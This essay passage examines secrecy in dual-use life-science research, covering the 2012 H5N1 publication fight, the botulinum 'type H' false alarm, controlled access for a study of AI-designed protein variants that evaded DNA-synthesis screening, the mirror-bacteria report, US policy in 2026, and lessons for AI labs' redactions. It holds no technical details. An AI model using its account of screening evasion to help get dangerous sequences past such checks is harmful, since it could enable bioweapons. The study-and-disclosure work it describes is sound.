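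Removing the details might even have made it harder to watch for the virus. Under a 2011 WHO agreement, countries that share flu samples are supposed to share in the benefits of the research. If American officials withheld findings based on those samples, some countries might have stopped sending samples.

The government could not insist either, because it had paid for the research but had no authority over the journals, which delayed publication voluntarily. *Nature* commissioned its own assessment of the risks, decided to publish in full, and announced that it would not consider redacting key details or restricting access to a paper in future. The editors of *Science* disagreed and supported an international system for sharing such details with people who needed them.

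### The arguments about the risk

Supporters of publication argued that health officials could look for the mutations in birds and other animals, which might give early warning of a pandemic and help vaccine makers choose strains to prepare for. Some also thought the danger was exaggerated. *Should the new flu stay secret or does secrecy kill*, by the science writer Carl Zimmer, quotes a scientist who argued that ferrets couldn't show how the virus would spread among people, so Fouchier's finding enabled nothing "except more experiments".

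That last argument weakens the cases both for and against publication. If the ferret results reveal little about people, terrorists can't do much with the mutations and health officials can't rely on them for early warning.

The six dissenters doubted the early warning for other reasons. They thought natural viruses might follow a different path from the laboratory ones, and officials who concentrated on the published mutations might overlook more important changes. They also thought existing surveillance was too slow to catch a highly transmissible virus before it spread. Michael Osterholm, one of the six, complained in a leaked letter that the information presented to the board was "one-sided". He wrote that the board had heard how useful the findings would be for surveillance but nothing about whether surveillance was good enough to use them.

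Osterholm also disclosed that Fouchier had since found a mutation that made it much easier to produce a transmissible virus. The board had approved one paper without a plan for a more dangerous follow-up. It said that information enabling someone to build a virus that was both lethal and airborne shouldn't go into the published version, and it urged the government to quickly create a system for controlled access.

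No attack is known to have used either paper, but that doesn't settle who was right. If publication had created, say, a 1 in 200 chance of an attack each year, the probability of 14 years without one would still be about 93 percent (0.995^14). The people who wanted redaction feared a rare catastrophe, and 14 quiet years can't rule that out. The promised early warning is easier to judge, since officials can say whether they used the mutations and whether doing so helped.

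### Botulinum "type H"

In 2013 researchers in California reported a new botulinum toxin, from bacteria that had infected a baby. Botulinum toxin paralyses its victims, and doctors treat them with antibodies called antitoxins, which neutralise it. None of the standard antitoxins had worked against the new toxin in the usual mouse test, so the researchers proposed adding it to the seven known types as an eighth, type H.

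The researchers who discovered the toxin published their finding but withheld its gene sequence, because someone might use the sequence to make a poison that doctors couldn't treat. This was sensible given what they knew. Readers learned that the toxin existed, and few of them needed the sequence.

The whole case for secrecy depended on the claim that no antitoxin worked, and other scientists needed the toxin or its sequence to test that claim. Johnson, who had studied these bacteria for 30 years, questioned in *Validity of Botulinum Neurotoxin Serotype H* (2014) whether the toxin was a separate type. The Californian researchers' strain went to other laboratories for testing only after the first report.

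A group from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the University of Wisconsin then compared the gene with those of known toxins and tested existing treatments. They reported in *A Novel Botulinum Neurotoxin, Previously Reported as Serotype H* (2016) that the toxin was a hybrid with regions resembling types A and F, and that the type A antitoxin neutralised it. CIDRAP quotes the group's conclusion that the toxin was a variant of type A, and Harvard Medical School's *Uncovering Toxin X* calls type H "a false alarm".

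The correction first appeared online in June 2015, about 20 months after the original report. Until then, doctors and officials had reason to believe that the toxin was untreatable, when in fact they could treat it. Withholding the sequence kept the evidence from the people best placed to find the mistake, which prolonged the belief that the sequence needed to be withheld.

The lack of an early independent test did more damage than withholding the sequence. The Californian researchers could have sent the strain to the CDC and one sceptical laboratory before announcing an eighth type. Those laboratories might have found the working antitoxin while the sequence stayed private.

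### Tiered access for AI-designed proteins

*Science* got a chance to use controlled access in October 2025, when it published a paper by Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues, from Microsoft and several biosecurity and DNA companies. DNA manufacturers use software to screen orders for sequences resembling those of known toxins and pathogens. AI design tools can rewrite a protein's sequence so that it looks unfamiliar, though the protein may still work the same way.

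Wittmann and colleagues used such tools to design more than 70,000 variants of 72 dangerous proteins, then ran the variants through four screening programs. Many got through. The team made none of the proteins, so it didn't know how many would have worked. Before publishing, it privately told the programs' developers what it had found and helped them improve the programs, as software researchers do in coordinated vulnerability disclosure. The improved programs caught about 97 percent of the variants that seemed most likely to work.

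The remaining 3 percent made it risky to publish everything, because someone with the full data and code could look for designs that still escape detection. The paper therefore gives the general method and overall results, and a nonprofit, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), controls access to the rest.

When the paper came out, Horvitz described how this works. A researcher who wants the material tells IBBIS who they are, where they work and what they plan to do with it. A committee of biosecurity experts decides whether the person is a legitimate researcher with a relevant project. IBBIS has sorted the material into tiers by how dangerous it is, from low-risk summaries up to working software, so an applicant can receive only what the project requires. Successful applicants sign an agreement that sets out how they may use the material and forbids them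 to disclose it.

The restrictions have no fixed end date. IBBIS can release material that is no longer hazardous, and another trusted organisation is to take over if IBBIS closes. An open-ended restriction gives more protection than a deadline if the hazard lasts, but outsiders pressing for release can't point to a missed deadline, which they can do with a software flaw.

These terms resolve most of the questions that the 2012 WHO meeting could not. It helped that the authors and the journal agreed on the terms before publication. Their problem was also easier, because perhaps a few dozen specialists need to study how screening software fails, whereas flu surveillance depends on laboratories and health ministries worldwide. A signed promise won't stop someone who has lied on the application. But a researcher who doubts the 97 percent figure can ask for the data and check it, which nobody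 outside the original team could do with type H in 2013.

### A long argument against building something

When a group of scientists argued against creating mirror bacteria in December 2024, they published far more than a warning. Many of life's molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images, like a left and a right hand, and living things mostly use only one. A mirror bacterium, which nobody has made, would be built from the opposite forms.

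The group's 299-page technical report accompanied a shorter article by 38 scientists in *Science*. The group argued that immune systems in people, animals and plants might fail to recognise a mirror bacterium, because they detect microbes partly by the shape of their molecules. The viruses and other predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might also fail to attack it. If so, the bacterium could cause lethal infections and spread through the environment with little to stop it. The group recommended that nobody build one, and that funders refuse to support attempts to do so, unless strong evidence emerged that it would be safe.

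A bare statement would probably have persuaded no one. Several of the scientists had been interested in making mirror cells, and they were asking colleagues to give up years of promising work because of a danger that nobody had observed. With the reasoning published, immunologists could check the argument about immunity and ecologists the one about predators, and point out any mistakes. David Relman of Stanford University, one of the 38, had voted against publishing Fouchier's paper in 2012, so he didn't support this much openness as a general principle.

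The difference is what a reader could do with each document. The techniques behind the flu experiments were in common use, so anyone with the right laboratory could try to repeat the experiments. The mirror report estimated that building a mirror bacterium would take at least another decade of difficult research. It carried an idea hazard, since it told potential attackers about a weapon they might not have considered, but governments had years to respond before anyone could build the bacterium.

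Scientists still disagree about whether to ban such work now, but the report has let people on both sides argue about specific evidence instead of its authors' reputations. It hasn't proved that mirror bacteria would be catastrophic, because that would require someone to make one.

### US policy in late 2026

The U.S. government now tries to settle these disputes before an experiment begins. In 2011 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded both flu teams, did not know how sensitive the results were until the teams submitted them to journals. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, dated 20 July 2026, bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". It replaces a 2024 policy that required closer oversight of such work.

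The ban covers experiments that meet two conditions. First, the experiment must aim at one of seven outcomes or carry a substantial risk of producing one. These outcomes include making a pathogen more harmful or more transmissible, making vaccines less effective, and recreating an extinct pathogen. Second, the experiment must be capable of causing serious harm to society. Under the policy, such harm could include an information hazard, so officials may refuse to fund an experiment partly because of what people could learn from the results. The two H5N1 projects would probably get no federal money today.

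The ban, which came 19 months after the scientists' report, also covers creating mirror organisms. It generally doesn't cover purely computational research, so a study like Wittmann's could still receive funding.

A single independent body must review any experiment that might be dangerous gain-of-function research before an agency can fund it. The reviewers should normally finish within 90 days and must publish an annual report on their recommendations, leaving out sensitive material. Researchers and institutions that break the rules can lose their funding and be barred from federal life sciences grants for up to five years.

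The policy is much less strict about publication. It suggests that journals consider extra review for sensitive manuscripts, and it lets funders require precautions such as warning a journal before submission. It doesn't create the controlled-access system that the board urgently requested in 2012.

Privately funded research is the largest gap in federal oversight. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) notes that federal policy generally doesn't cover it, apart from rules on possessing and transferring certain dangerous agents. Under the new policy, institutions that take federal money must report their privately funded work of this kind once a year, while those that take none are only "strongly encouraged" to follow similar procedures. Officials are considering further laws.

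Much of the system is unfinished. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) explains that agencies have until mid-January 2027 to put the policy into practice, and that research the government suspended in 2025 stays suspended until they do. *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu, reports that 40 projects were suspended, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

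Even some supporters of tighter rules dislike the wording. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has campaigned for stricter controls, thinks agencies could apply it in ways that range "from too permissive to too restrictive", according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University believes the policy is meant to discourage infectious disease research in general. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026) warned that stopping some of the research the policy covers would make the country less able to respond to outbreaks. Researchers can't easily tell in advance whether an experiment could have serious consequences for society, so cautious ones may drop work that the policy would have allowed.

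### Who decides what to remove

Fouchier and Kawaoka wanted to publish everything, and other people asked them to take details out, so readers had no reason to suspect the two scientists of hiding weak results. An AI lab decides for itself which details are too dangerous to include in a system card, and it may also benefit if critics never see them, so its deletions deserve more suspicion.

The funder, the advisory board, two journals, the WHO's experts and the Dutch government could also each examine or delay the flu papers, and they didn't all want the same thing. An AI lab pays for its own research and publishes its own documents, so outside reviewers see the evidence only if the lab invites them or a law requires it. The American government's main power over dangerous biology is refusing to fund it, which has no effect on a company that doesn't need the money. A privately funded biology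 laboratory is a closer comparison, and federal rules barely apply to it.

Unlike the officials of 2012, labs can choose recipients and bind them by contract without waiting for governments to agree on a system, as Anthropic did with its partners in Project Glasswing. But a lab that wants to show sensitive evidence to foreign experts should check export-control law first. The exemption for basic research depends on open publication, so a lab that publishes only part of its findings might lose it, as the flu researchers did.

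Redaction may also protect an AI lab's methods better than it would have protected Fouchier's. Flu researchers could have guessed the missing details because the techniques were familiar. An AI lab may have found something nobody outside it would think to try.

The type H case is a warning about claims that no defence works, such as Anthropic's claim in May 2026 that no company had strong enough safeguards for a model like Mythos Preview. A lab that withholds a model for that reason should let a sceptical outside team try to build the missing safeguard, and repeat the attempt as safeguards improve. Otherwise it may keep withholding the model long after the reason no longer applies.

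Labs could also report disagreement as the advisory board did. The board published its vote on Fouchier's paper, with both the majority's and the minority's reasons, without revealing any mutations. Anthropic and OpenAI could just as safely say whether their experts were divided over withholding a model, and why.
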